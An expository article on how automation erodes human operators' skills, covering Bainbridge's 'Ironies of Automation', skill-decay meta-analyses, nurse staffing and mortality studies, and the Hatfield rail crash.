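# Deskilling of human operators and delayed degradation under automation

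## What people still do in an automated operation

Deskilling is a decline in the skill available to do a task. Automation can hide this decline for a long time, because machines do the task on ordinary days and people need the skill only when the machines fail. An organization's everyday results may hold steady or even improve while it loses the practice, or the people, that kept its work sound. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem in process plants and aircraft. Later writers have applied the idea to medicine, office administration, large software services and the supervision of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

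Operators are the people who run, watch or maintain a technical system, such as control-room workers in a chemical plant, airline pilots, or engineers who keep a company's servers working. Even highly automated systems still have operators. In *Ironies of Automation*, the starting point for much later discussion, Bainbridge (1983) quotes an earlier remark that electric power networks still need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement.

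### Plant, cockpit and software service

Operators do five kinds of work. They steer the system in ordinary operation (routine control), check that it behaves as it should (monitoring), work out why when it doesn't (diagnosis), keep equipment and procedures in order (maintenance), and do what the automated system normally does when they must (takeover).

In a process plant, routine control means holding temperatures, pressures and flows at their targets and moving them smoothly to new targets when production changes. Automation may cover only some modes of operation. Bainbridge gives the example of a plant where normal operation and shutdown are automatic, while people handle startup and abnormal conditions such as faults, outages and unfamiliar cases.

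Airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring flight deck systems, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The audit cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that automation is in use for 90 percent of flight time. Hand-flying is still part of the job. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) lists it alongside managing the automated systems, monitoring, and controlling the aircraft's energy (roughly, its speed and height taken together). Airlines must now also teach monitoring as a distinct duty, and the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) gives guidance on how to define it and train for it.

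Software services also have operators. Many companies call them site reliability engineers, a title that began at Google. The automation chapter of Google's book on the profession lists their routine jobs: creating user accounts, releasing new versions of programs, changing settings, and preparing new clusters of machines for use. Another is failover, the switch from one copy of a database to a standby copy. For the database behind Google's advertising products, a failover by hand took 30 to 90 minutes. In 2009 the team finished a program that completed 95 percent of failovers in under 30 seconds, and the time the team spent on mundane operational work dropped by 95 percent. No engineer could match that speed by hand, so an engineer who takes over when the automatic switch fails has to find out why it failed and restore the service some other way.

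People also have to maintain the automation itself. Google's engineers found that scripts for setting up clusters became outdated when they were kept separate from the systems they configured, because those systems kept changing.

AI has recently taken on parts of the diagnosis. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes five levels of autonomy at Google. At the first level, people do everything. At the second, software monitors and investigates while a person decides and acts. At the third, the software can also carry out the remedy once a person approves it. At the fourth, it handles specific, well-defined scenarios alone and people handle the novel ones. At the fifth, it runs the whole response. An agent called AI Operator is already the first responder to alerts. It acts alone on minor incidents and needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. When it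 cannot identify the cause, or when a case falls outside its safe limits, it passes the case to a person with a record of its investigation.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw the same pattern in the process plants of the early 1980s. Her paper is five pages long, and its central argument rests on four premises:

1. Automation leaves people to monitor the system, and to take over or call a more experienced colleague when it goes wrong.
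2. People keep a skill only by practicing it.
3. Automation removes the practice.
4. Takeover comes in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual.

Operators have therefore lost skill by the time they face work that is harder than routine operation ever was.

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the remaining tasks, without planning those tasks as a job. Bainbridge calls the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and operators often get little support for doing them.

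An operator who takes over from automation needs manual control skill to stabilize the process and cognitive skill to find the fault. Bainbridge illustrates manual skill with the task of moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator brings the output smoothly to its target with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. They differ mostly in gain (how large a correction they make for a given error) and timing, and Bainbridge expects these refinements to be lost first when an operator stops practicing.

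A simple calculation, which is not in her paper, shows why gain matters so much. Suppose the temperature is off target by an error *e*, and at each step the operator makes a correction of *k* times the error, where *k* is the gain. The next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 1, the process goes straight to target. With *k* = 1.8, an error of 10 degrees becomes −8, then 6.4, then about −5.1, so the temperature swings above and below the target as it settles. Above *k* = 2, each swing is bigger than the last. Poor timing does similar damage. An operator with *k* = 1 who acts again before the first correction has reached the gauge will correct the same error twice and overshoot by the full original error.

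A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching an automated process may control it like a beginner. The operator has to wait and see what each action does, where an expert would act at once from knowledge of the process. If the temperature swings, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. Undoing the effects of clumsy control takes further effort, and a real fault may be developing in the meantime.

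Automation also weakens operators' cognitive skills, because people retrieve knowledge from memory less efficiently when they rarely use it. Bainbridge adds that operators develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and getting feedback on whether it was right. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is not a substitute. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

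The claim that skill needs practice is empirical, and of the four it has the strongest support in psychology. But the studies she cites for the oscillation example compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They did not retest experienced operators after years of monitoring. The claim that a veteran turns back into a beginner is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on how fast the particular skill declines, which varies a great deal between skills.

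Whether automation deprives operators of practice depends on the workplace. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms all day get plenty of experience controlling the process. She also knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Operators lose the most practice where automation works best, so she suggests that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

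The premise about takeover combines the claims that people take over in abnormal conditions and that these conditions demand more skill. The first is nearly true by definition, since people step in only when something has gone wrong, although an autopilot can disconnect in calm air with nothing else amiss. The second is an empirical claim, which Bainbridge hedges with "one can argue". It does not hold for every fault. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, she recommends an automatic shutdown, which takes hardly any skill. If a failure unfolds within seconds, no one can respond fast enough, and she recommends that engineers build a reliable automatic response or, where the consequences of failure are unacceptable, not build the process at all. Her argument applies most strongly to systems, such as an aircraft in flight, that somebody has to stabilize rather than switch off and that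 allow some time to think.

The starting premise, that people still monitor the system and take over when needed, describes how designers divided the work in 1983. Google's engineers apply Bainbridge's reasoning to software, arguing that operators lose fluency and their understanding of what the system should be doing goes out of date. They add a difficulty that she did not raise. Later versions of a software service can lack the functions that once let a person do the job by hand, so even operators who had kept their skills could not use them.

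Papapanagiotou and colleagues go further and call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills that cannot scale. They want engineers to design safety limits for the agents and check their performance. They disagree with the remedy more than with the argument. If software could run every incident from start to finish, the premise that people must sometimes take over would be false, and losing intervention skill would matter little. As long as AI Operator hands its unsolved cases to an engineer, engineers still need to be able to solve them.

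### How an operation loses skill

Bainbridge's main case is an individual who loses a skill by no longer practicing it, which is called skill decay. Deskilling can also happen when an organization gives the work to less qualified people, when the people who know the system leave, or when newcomers never acquire the skill.

An operation can lose a skill because its operators stop practicing or because the skilled ones leave, and the two losses show up differently. Imagine a plant with ten operators, three of whom can restart it from cold by hand. If those three stop practicing, testing each person before and after will reveal the decline. If they retire instead, the remaining seven will score the same as before, even though none of them can restart the plant by hand. Tests of individuals measure skill decay well, but finding skills lost through departures requires a count of who can do what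 on each shift.

Google's account of preparing new clusters includes two of the routes to deskilling. People who knew less about the systems took over the work, and new engineers lost a training exercise. The service teams originally did this work themselves and often gave it to new engineers, because it exposed them to the insides of the service. To save time, many of those teams then handed the running of their automation to a single "turnup team". Work sped up at first. But the affected systems were changing more than a thousand times a day, and the people who now ran into the automation's errors were no longer experts in the services. The automation began to miss new steps and fail on new settings, and this drop in quality took a while to slow the work down. Google does not report whether later recruits knew less because they had missed the exercise.

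Medical educators use "deskilling" more narrowly. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for skills lost through disuse and call the failure to acquire a competency "never-skilling". They add "mis-skilling", in which a trainee acquires a flawed competency that looks like real learning. Because mis-skilled doctors are confident and fluent, they are harder to spot than untrained ones. Refresher practice can restore a lost skill, but someone who never learned it needs the whole training, and someone who learned it wrongly has to unlearn something first.

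Office staff lose knowledge too, though the evidence is more indirect. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* and concluded that successful automation can lead staff to rely on the system and lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity. Most of those articles studied people controlling technical systems, often in emergencies. The paper proposes that the finding also applies to office work such as invoices and approvals, but leaves this for others to test.

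### Three other reasons for a missed alarm

An operator who has lost no skill can still fail when taking over from the automation. Three other problems lead to the same visible failure, and writers on automation often discuss them together with lost skill.

An operator who is not controlling a system loses track of its present state, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. SA Technologies, the consultancy of the engineer Mica Endsley, who did much to define the field, describes it as difficulty in staying aware of the state of the automation and the system, usually called situation awareness. Bainbridge had described the same problem in process control. An operator in active control works from a set of predictions and decisions about the process, not a list of readings, and the set takes time to build. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel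 for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly cannot prepare this way. Great Circle (2026), in a post on AI tools for software operations, separates the loss of awareness from the loss of skill by time scale. The pilot of an automated aircraft is less aware of what is happening now and, over the years, becomes less practiced at handling it. A good briefing can restore awareness within minutes but cannot restore lost skill.

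Reduced vigilance is a failure to look, or to notice while looking. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, since people can record numbers without noticing the values. Complacency is similar but comes from trust rather than tiredness, as operators check less after a long run without faults. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, draw on earlier work by Parasuraman and Manzey, among others, to explain why people sometimes over-rely on highly reliable automation until it first fails.

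Automation bias occurs when an operator sees both the evidence and an automated aid's wrong advice, and follows the advice. To distinguish this from lost ability, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran experiments that measured both how far people followed a faulty aid and how well they performed when they returned to manual work.

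In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents suffer at once from fading skills, poor situation awareness, automation bias and "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. This combination is plausible, and it makes a single failure of oversight hard to interpret, because any of these problems could have caused it and each needs a different remedy.

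A hypothetical incident shows the difficulty. An automatic controller keeps a chemical reactor's temperature steady by opening a cooling valve. As deposits slowly clog the cooling pipes, the controller opens the valve wider, so the temperature stays on target. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure in this way. At 3:10 a.m., the message "valve 92 percent open" appears silently on the operator's screen. Beside it, a diagnostic aid displays "probable sensor fault, no action needed", and the operator does nothing. Forty minutes later the valve is fully open, the temperature climbs, and the safety system shuts the reactor down.

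The plant's log would be the same under any of four explanations. An investigator could tell them apart by putting the operator through the same case in a simulator and changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | What happened at 3:10 | Change that should bring the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | The operator read the message but could not work out that a wide-open valve at a steady temperature means failing cooling | Retraining; a briefing, a loud alarm or removal of the aid should not be enough |
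| Out of the loop | The operator did not know that production had dropped at midnight, and took 92 percent for a normal full-load reading | A short briefing on the current state of the plant |
| Reduced vigilance or complacency | The operator never noticed the message | A loud alarm, the same message early in the watch, or recent experience of real faults |
| Automation bias | The operator suspected a cooling problem but accepted the aid's verdict | The same screen without the aid's verdict |

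The most informative single test makes the three easy changes together. The investigator briefs a rested operator on the state of the plant, points out the valve message and removes the aid's verdict, but keeps the familiar displays, because unfamiliar ones would also hinder the operator. An operator who still cannot explain the reading lacks the skill. If the operator explains it at once, the skill was already there, and the investigator can reverse the changes one at a time to find which of them made the difference.

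Even a clear failure on that run shows only that the operator lacks the skill now. To call it deskilling, the investigator needs to compare the result with the operator's earlier results or with those of the crew who ran the reactor before the controller arrived. Accident records seldom contain the earlier results needed for this. The DOT Office of Inspector General reported that pilots used to automation can make errors when they face an unexpected event or switch to manual flying. That pattern is as consistent with skilled crews losing track of what the aircraft is doing as it is with rusty flying skills.

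## Replacing skilled staff with less qualified people

Besides unintended skill decay, an operation can also lose skill when managers deliberately give jobs to people with less training, who cost less or are easier to find. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, a study of an English hospital, describes a health service that relies on unregistered nursing assistants because budgets are tight and registered nurses are scarce. Cost has also been a motive for staff and training cuts at refineries and for layoffs at software companies.

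### The economics of dividing a job

Almost two centuries ago, Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, pointed out that different steps of a job need different amounts of skill and strength. P2P Foundation's *Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century* quotes his argument that an owner who separates the steps "can purchase exactly the precise quantity of both which is necessary for each process". An owner who hires one person for the whole job has to pay the rate for its hardest step, even while that person is doing the easier ones.

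In a hypothetical repair shop, four technicians each spend two hours a day diagnosing faults and six hours on cleaning, lubrication and records. At $40 an hour, they cost $1,280 a day. If helpers at $20 an hour can do the simple work, the shop can get the same work done for $800, with one technician diagnosing faults for eight hours and three helpers doing the rest. But the shop now has only one person who can diagnose a fault, and none when that person is ill. The helpers never take part in a diagnosis, so they are not learning to become technicians. The remaining technician gets four times as much practice as before, so a test of that person's skill might well show an improvement.

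The American writer Harry Braverman built a general theory on this principle in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*, a retrospective written fifty years later, describes the book as the founding text of a school of research on work. Braverman argued that managers study a skilled job, take the planning out of it and leave workers with simple steps. According to Links' *The raw material of exploitation*, they do this to control workers as well as costs, because people without specialized knowledge are interchangeable. In Braverman's words, capitalism "systematically destroys all-around skills where they exist". Defenders of Babbage's principle say that it preserves scarce skills by reserving experts for work that only they can do, which Braverman dismissed as mythology. Both views have some merit in the repair shop, where dividing the work makes good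 use of the last technician but also makes technicians scarcer.

Critics, including Attewell in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), raised theoretical, empirical and methodological objections to the claim that work as a whole was losing skill. Historical research of the same period confirmed that many crafts had disappeared but suggested that industrialization created as many skills as it destroyed. Census data showed little change in the distribution of skill across major occupations, and British surveys from the mid-1980s found that the skill requirements of jobs had risen markedly.

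Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) explains that computers that control a process also produce information about it, which someone has to interpret. In the paper mills Zuboff studied, workers who had judged pulp by touch and smell had to learn to infer its condition from figures on a screen. Zuboff thought managers could either develop this skill in their workers or keep the information to themselves. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that new kinds of work create new areas of expertise that employers pay extra for.

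These replies are convincing about the economy as a whole, but they apply much less to a single operation, because the new skills often belong to other people in other places. If a railway loses its metallurgists, another company's hiring of data analysts does not help it judge cracked rails. Braverman could be wrong about the general trend in work and still be right about what happened in a particular plant.

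### Which tasks the machine takes

Automation can raise or lower the skill a job requires. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that which happens depends on whether the automated tasks need more expertise than the remaining ones. A task can be among the harder parts of one occupation and the easier parts of another, so automating it may replace experts in the first and make expertise more important in the second.

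If a technician's job consists of four equal tasks that take five years, three years, one year and one year to learn, the average is 2.5 years. Training time is only a stand-in for expertise here. Automating a one-year task raises the average for the remaining three to 3 years. Automating the five-year task lowers it to about 1.7 years, and anyone with three years' training can now do the whole job. Either way, the occupation loses a quarter of its tasks. In his MIT lecture slides (2026), Autor uses the same fraction to set out the predicted effects.

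| Effect of automating 25 percent of tasks | Expert tasks automated | Inexpert tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | Rises | Rises |
| Average expertise of the remaining work | Falls | Rises |
| Employment in the occupation | Rises | Level or falls |
| Wages | Level or fall | Rise |

Historically, wages fell and employment grew in occupations where automation removed expert tasks, and the opposite happened where it removed inexpert ones, according to MIT's summary of the paper. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) explains that wages fell because automation let many more people do the job, and their competition held pay down even though each worker became more productive.

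A company that automates diagnosis no longer needs diagnosticians on an ordinary day, so it has a commercial reason to fill the next vacancy with a less qualified person on lower pay. It may even employ more people than before, in which case its headcount would not show the loss of skill.

However, the account treats an automated task as gone from the job, which overlooks the needs of an operation that still depends on human takeover. The five-year skill in the example is no longer part of the daily work or the hiring requirements, but by Bainbridge's argument somebody still needs it when the diagnostic software fails. Wages mostly reflect the value of skill in ordinary work, so a fall in the price of diagnosis is poor evidence that the operation can do without the skill.

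### Nurses, assistants and patient deaths

Hospital wards provide the best numbers on what happens when less qualified people do monitoring work. Much of a nurse's job is noticing that a patient is getting worse and calling for help in time. Hospitals differ in how much of this work they give to assistants, and they all record deaths. Researchers call the balance "skill mix", which Twigg, Kutzer and colleagues (2019), in a systematic review of skill mix and patient outcomes, define as the share of total nursing hours that registered nurses provide. The wards in these studies did not automate the work, so the results concern substitution alone.

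Linda Aiken and colleagues produced the best-known estimate in *Nursing skill mix in European hospitals* (2017). They surveyed about 13,000 nurses at 243 hospitals in six countries and combined the answers with discharge records for about 275,000 surgical patients. After adjusting for patient and hospital differences, they found that the odds of death were 11 percent lower for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of nursing staff who were professional nurses.

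An average ward in the study had four professional nurses and two other caregivers for 25 patients. Replacing one of the nurses with an assistant would be associated with 21 percent higher odds of death. This figure follows from the first result: the replacement lowers the professional share from 67 to 50 percent, a drop of 16.7 points, so an odds ratio of 0.89 per 10-point increase becomes 0.89 to the power of −1.67, or about 1.21. The researchers did not observe hospitals making this replacement.

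The difference is small in absolute terms. *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality* reports that about 1.2 percent of the surgical patients died in an earlier study by Aiken's group. At that rate, 21 percent higher odds would mean two or three more deaths per thousand patients. A ward that treats a thousand such patients a year expects about 12 deaths, but chance alone moves that number up or down by three or four, so its managers could not see the effect in their own figures.

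Aiken's study is cross-sectional and compares different hospitals over the same period. A hospital that can attract nurses may also attract better surgeons or have more money for equipment. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single profession may overestimate that profession's effect for similar reasons. Griffiths, Ball and colleagues (2016), in *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality*, accounted for doctors and support workers across 137 English hospital trusts and still found higher mortality among medical patients where each registered nurse covered more occupied beds.

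The literature is also less varied than the number of papers suggests. *The Association between the Mental Health Nurse-to-Registered Nurse Ratio and Patient Outcomes* found that 15 of 20 studies on nurses' education came from an overlapping group of authors and used essentially the same method. The researchers asked nurses about staffing and took aggregated death figures from hospital records. Such data cannot show whether the patients who died had received more of their care from less qualified staff.

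*The Association between Nursing Skill Mix and Patient Outcomes* describes a study in which Yakusheva and colleagues calculated, for each of 8,526 patients, the share of care given by nurses with a bachelor's degree. A 10 percent increase in that share was associated with 11 percent lower odds of death. However, all 1,477 staff in the study were nurses, so it compares nurses' levels of education and does not show the effect of replacing nurses with assistants.

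Other studies compare a ward with itself on different days, which removes lasting differences between hospitals. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* used this method to follow patients through an English hospital. Each day a patient spent with registered-nurse hours below the ward's average raised the hazard of death by 3 percent. Extra assistants did not make up for missing nurses, since mortality was higher when assistant staffing was unusually low or unusually high. Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, matched staff rosters to patient records in three hospitals. One more 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with about 10 percent lower odds of death on the ward that day, and an extra senior nurse had roughly twice the effect of an extra junior one. They found no association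 for support workers.

These daily comparisons come closer to establishing cause and effect, but they measure temporary shortages. They cannot show what happens when a ward runs for years with fewer experienced nurses to train new ones, which matters most for deskilling.

Some reviews offer less support for the case for skilled nurses. *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?* found no relation between skill mix and deaths in hospital. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals* found that seven of 12 studies linked more registered nurses to lower mortality, though the effects were typically small. In one of them, an additional nurse hour per patient per day lowered the odds of death by less than 1 percent.

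A higher proportion of registered nurses probably saves lives, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and Aiken's 21 percent is better read as a high estimate than as a forecast. The financial case for replacing them with less qualified staff is also weak. According to *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission*, most research finds that a lower proportion of registered nurses is associated with more adverse outcomes and with unchanged or higher net costs. Babbage's calculation counts the wages saved but not the cost of problems that nobody caught early.

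### The Hatfield derailment

On October 17, 2000, an express train from London to Leeds derailed near Hatfield at 185 km/h. Four people died and more than 70 were injured. A rail had shattered under the train, into more than 300 pieces according to BreakingNews.ie. Official investigators spent years on the accident and found unusually direct evidence of knowledge the track's owner had lost.

The rail failed from rolling contact fatigue, in which repeated pressure from wheels starts many fine cracks close together on the rail's surface. The cracks grow slowly at a shallow angle, then turn downward and spread faster. Because they are so close together, the rail can break into fragments instead of snapping cleanly across.

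The state-owned British Rail maintained its own track and studied this kind of fatigue in the 1970s at its Railway Technical Centre, whose experts any department could consult. In 1994, as part of privatization, the government transferred the track to a new company, Railtrack, which supervised contractors who did the maintenance. The contractor at Hatfield was the construction company Balfour Beatty. Roger Kemp, an engineering professor, writes that Railtrack passed much of British Rail's engineering knowledge to contractors. In *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, he quotes interviews from the official final report of 2006 with Railtrack staff involved in auditing the work. One manager could not follow discussions of track work because they were too technical. Another, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators, "I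 do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety."

Railtrack lacked basic records too. The Health and Safety Commission's *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (2002) called for systems that would let the company check how many defects its track had and whether inspectors were walking the line on schedule. It also called for this information to be kept when contractors changed. Each contractor had its own defect database at the time, as Bob Hazell explains in the magazine *Rail Engineer*. On the night of the crash, engineers searched these separate records to find out how widespread the cracking was. Hazell adds in *Rail management improvements and the reduction in broken rails since 2000* that some records counted individual cracks while others gave the length of track affected.

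The decline took about six years, if it began with the transfer of the track in 1994. Broken rails rose from around 670 that year to 952 in 1999/2000, an increase of 42 percent. Part of the increase was a return to normal, since the 40-year average was 750 according to Phillips in *Remembering Hatfield*. Traffic had also grown. But 952 was 27 percent above the average. In May 1999 Railtrack's head of track said that insufficiently skilled work was causing more rails to break, and a letter that December warned that the company's specification did not guard adequately against this type of fatigue.

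It is harder to say how far the lost knowledge caused the crash. The investigation board found that the train had run at the permitted speed over a rail already identified as being in poor condition. Rail Magazine's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* dates the discovery of the defects to 11 months before the accident. So the skill of finding a bad rail had survived, at least at this site. The failure came afterward, when the replacement was delayed and nobody lowered the speed limit in the meantime. It is reasonable to infer that an owner with strong engineers might have seen the danger in that delay and insisted on a lower limit, but an organization with many experts can also fail to replace a rail on time.

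The final report blamed Balfour Beatty for failing to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and Railtrack for failing to manage Balfour Beatty. The board's recommendations suggest other problems: contracts that might reward the wrong behavior, too little time on the track for maintenance, and possible conflict between punctuality targets and safety. Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000) quotes the conclusion of Members of Parliament that Railtrack itself was not confident it had managed its contractors adequately.

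The trains and the rails had changed as well. Kemp reports that the suspension of the coaches on the route was more than twice as stiff in turning as the previous model's, so it pushed harder along the rail in curves. Many of the devices that grease the rail in curves were not working. Hazell notes that Railtrack had adopted a harder-wearing rail without fully understanding that it was more brittle, and that newer trains no longer wore away small cracks as older ones had. Grinding could have removed the lightest cracks, but in the late 1990s Railtrack had only one grinding machine, which was in the country for only part of the year. Kemp was engineering director of the company that built the locomotive, and he puts much of the blame on the structure of the privatized industry, so his weighing of the causes calls for some caution. The interviews with managers come from the official report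 and do not depend on his view.

After the crash, Railtrack did not know where else a rail might shatter, so it imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions. The disruption helped push the company into insolvency. By 2021/22 the number of broken rails had fallen to 68. Railtrack and its successor, Network Rail, had created the post of rail management engineer, but they had also replaced a great deal of rail and bought grinders and better test equipment, and Kemp reports that subsidy rose by 200 percent. The recovery, like the crash, therefore does not isolate the value of knowledge. Hatfield is clear evidence that an owner can lose the ability to judge the work it pays for, but weaker evidence that this loss would have led to a derailment without the shortage of money and the changes in the trains.

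### When the tool makes up the difference

The idea of deskilling is harder to apply when the cheaper arrangement seems to work. Suppose a railway employs a metallurgist to examine broken rails and record why each one failed. It then replaces the metallurgist with a technician who photographs the break and reads the cause from an image-recognition program. The technician is right about routine breaks as often as the metallurgist was.

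The technician has not lost any skill and may be gaining some. If metallurgists are scarce, the program can also bring competent inspection to places that never had it. Autor and Thompson describe this as a benefit of automating expert tasks, because it opens the work to more people.

An episode from the years before Hatfield suggests what expertise may have been lost. Railway staff attributed many rail breaks to a tache ovale, an internal crack that grows from a tiny flaw in the steel, typically caused by hydrogen. Hazell thinks that rolling contact fatigue caused many of these breaks, and that staff misidentified them because the two kinds of fracture look similar to an untrained eye. Steel made since the mid-1970s contained very few such flaws, so breaks of this kind should have been dying out, but they were being reported more often. Someone who knew about the change in the steel therefore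 had a reason to distrust the records that no photograph could supply.

A program trained on those records would have learned the same mistake. The technician using it would have agreed with the official cause of failure nearly every time and so scored very well. The railway would lose the metallurgist's ability to notice when a case does not fit and to correct the categories when rails start to fail in a new way.

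Whether this counts as deskilling depends on the task. The available skill has not fallen for sorting familiar breaks with the program running, but it has fallen for finding out why rails are breaking. The term "deskilling" therefore means little unless the task, conditions and tools are specified.

Average accuracy is a poor way to find out. Suppose one break in a hundred is unusual. Both people get 95 percent of routine breaks right, but on unusual ones the metallurgist is right 80 percent of the time and the technician 20 percent. Their overall scores are 94.85 and 94.25 percent. To detect that gap reliably by ordinary statistical standards, the railway would need more than 20,000 breaks from each of them, over two decades' worth at the 1999/2000 rate. If it tested them only on unusual breaks, about a dozen each would be enough.

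The railway could therefore give both people a set of unusual breaks whose causes a laboratory has confirmed, and let the technician use the program. It could also include some routine breaks for which the program gives a wrong answer and some for which it gives none. A technician who fails only when the program gives no answer depends on it, which matters if the program is sometimes out of service. One who accepts wrong answers cannot check the program. One who cannot name the cause of an unusual break, but recognizes that it is unusual and asks for help, has kept the most important part of the skill, as long as the railway still has a metallurgist to ask.

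Such a test can only include kinds of failure that someone already understands. Before Hatfield, the industry did not regard rolling contact fatigue as a major concern, so an examiner in 1995 might well have left it out.

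## How fast unused skill declines

An organization can keep its skilled staff and still lose their skill if automation leaves them nothing to practice on. Researchers usually measure this skill decay by training people on a task, then testing them when training ends and again after a period without practice.

### What the experiments found

Every task has its own scoring, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale called an effect size, or *d*. This is the average score after the gap minus the average score at the end of training, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary between people). If trainees average 60 words a minute at the end of a typing course, with a standard deviation of 10, and average 50 a few months later, *d* is −1. The average trainee now types more slowly than about 84 percent of the group did at the end of the course.

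*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 178 such results after dropping 11 outliers.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
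| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The paper's abstract gives the loss after more than a year as −1.4, slightly more than the figure in its table, which is based on only three results. The paper also wrongly states that −1.4 means people performed at just under 92 percent of their earlier level. A *d* of −1.4 puts the average person's later score below about 92 percent of the original scores, which is a much larger loss.

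On average, people who went one to three months without practice appear to have lost less skill than people who went a week, mainly because the studies with short gaps used different tasks from those with long ones. Some of the tasks were artificial, such as memorizing nonsense syllables. When Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve physical movement, the loss of accuracy within the first week shrank to −0.13.

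The journal version of that dissertation, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pools 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports of all periods. Performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 on measures of speed and on measures that combined the two. People lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined measures.

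These averages are a poor guide to any particular skill, and the time since someone last did a job is, by itself, a weak basis for predicting how well they would do it today. In Tatel's analysis, the length of the gap explained only 14 percent of the variation between results for accuracy and 5 percent for speed. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from research relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss (−0.38) and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

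The type of task accounts for some of the rest. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and larger losses in accuracy (−1.00) than in speed (−0.32). Tatel warns that accuracy and speed are hard to compare, because a person who feels rusty may slow down to avoid mistakes. The test setting also seems to matter. People retested under changed conditions lost far more (−2.07) than people retested under the original ones (−0.94). Only four results involved changed conditions, but the finding is worrying for operators who must take over in abnormal conditions, which seldom resemble a training session.

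Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike a control room. Laboratory studies supplied 88 percent of the results in the 1998 analysis. Even in Tatel's larger collection, nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a week and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. In their 2020 review, *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, Vlasblom and colleagues found that novices who did not practice after initial training lost skill faster than novices who did. They also called for more research on complex skills outside medicine, the kind that most operators of plants, aircraft and software services need.

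### A constant survival rate

In the simplest model of skill decay, an operator keeps the same share *q* of their remaining skill through each period without practice, so *q*^*t* of the original skill is left after *t* periods. The half-life, the time at which *q*^*t* equals one half, is ln 2 / (−ln *q*) periods.

If an operator retains 90 percent of a skill each month, the half-life is 0.693 / 0.105, or 6.6 months. At 95 percent, it is 13.5 months, about twice as long. These half-lives are close to the measured ones for accuracy and speed, so they can be compared with the straight lines that Tatel fitted to the data.

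| Months without practice | Accuracy left, *q* = 0.90 | Accuracy left, straight line | Speed left, *q* = 0.95 | Speed left, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 68% | 86% | 83% |
| 6 | 53% | 52% | 74% | 72% |
| 12 | 28% | 20% | 54% | 52% |
| 15 | 21% | 5% | 46% | 42% |
| 24 | 8% | 0% | 29% | 12% |

The two descriptions give nearly the same estimates for the first six months and then diverge. The data include so few long gaps that it is hard to say which is more accurate after two years. Tatel also tried curves, but they fitted the speed data no better than a straight line did, and the ones that fitted the accuracy data better implied that skill sometimes improves during disuse.

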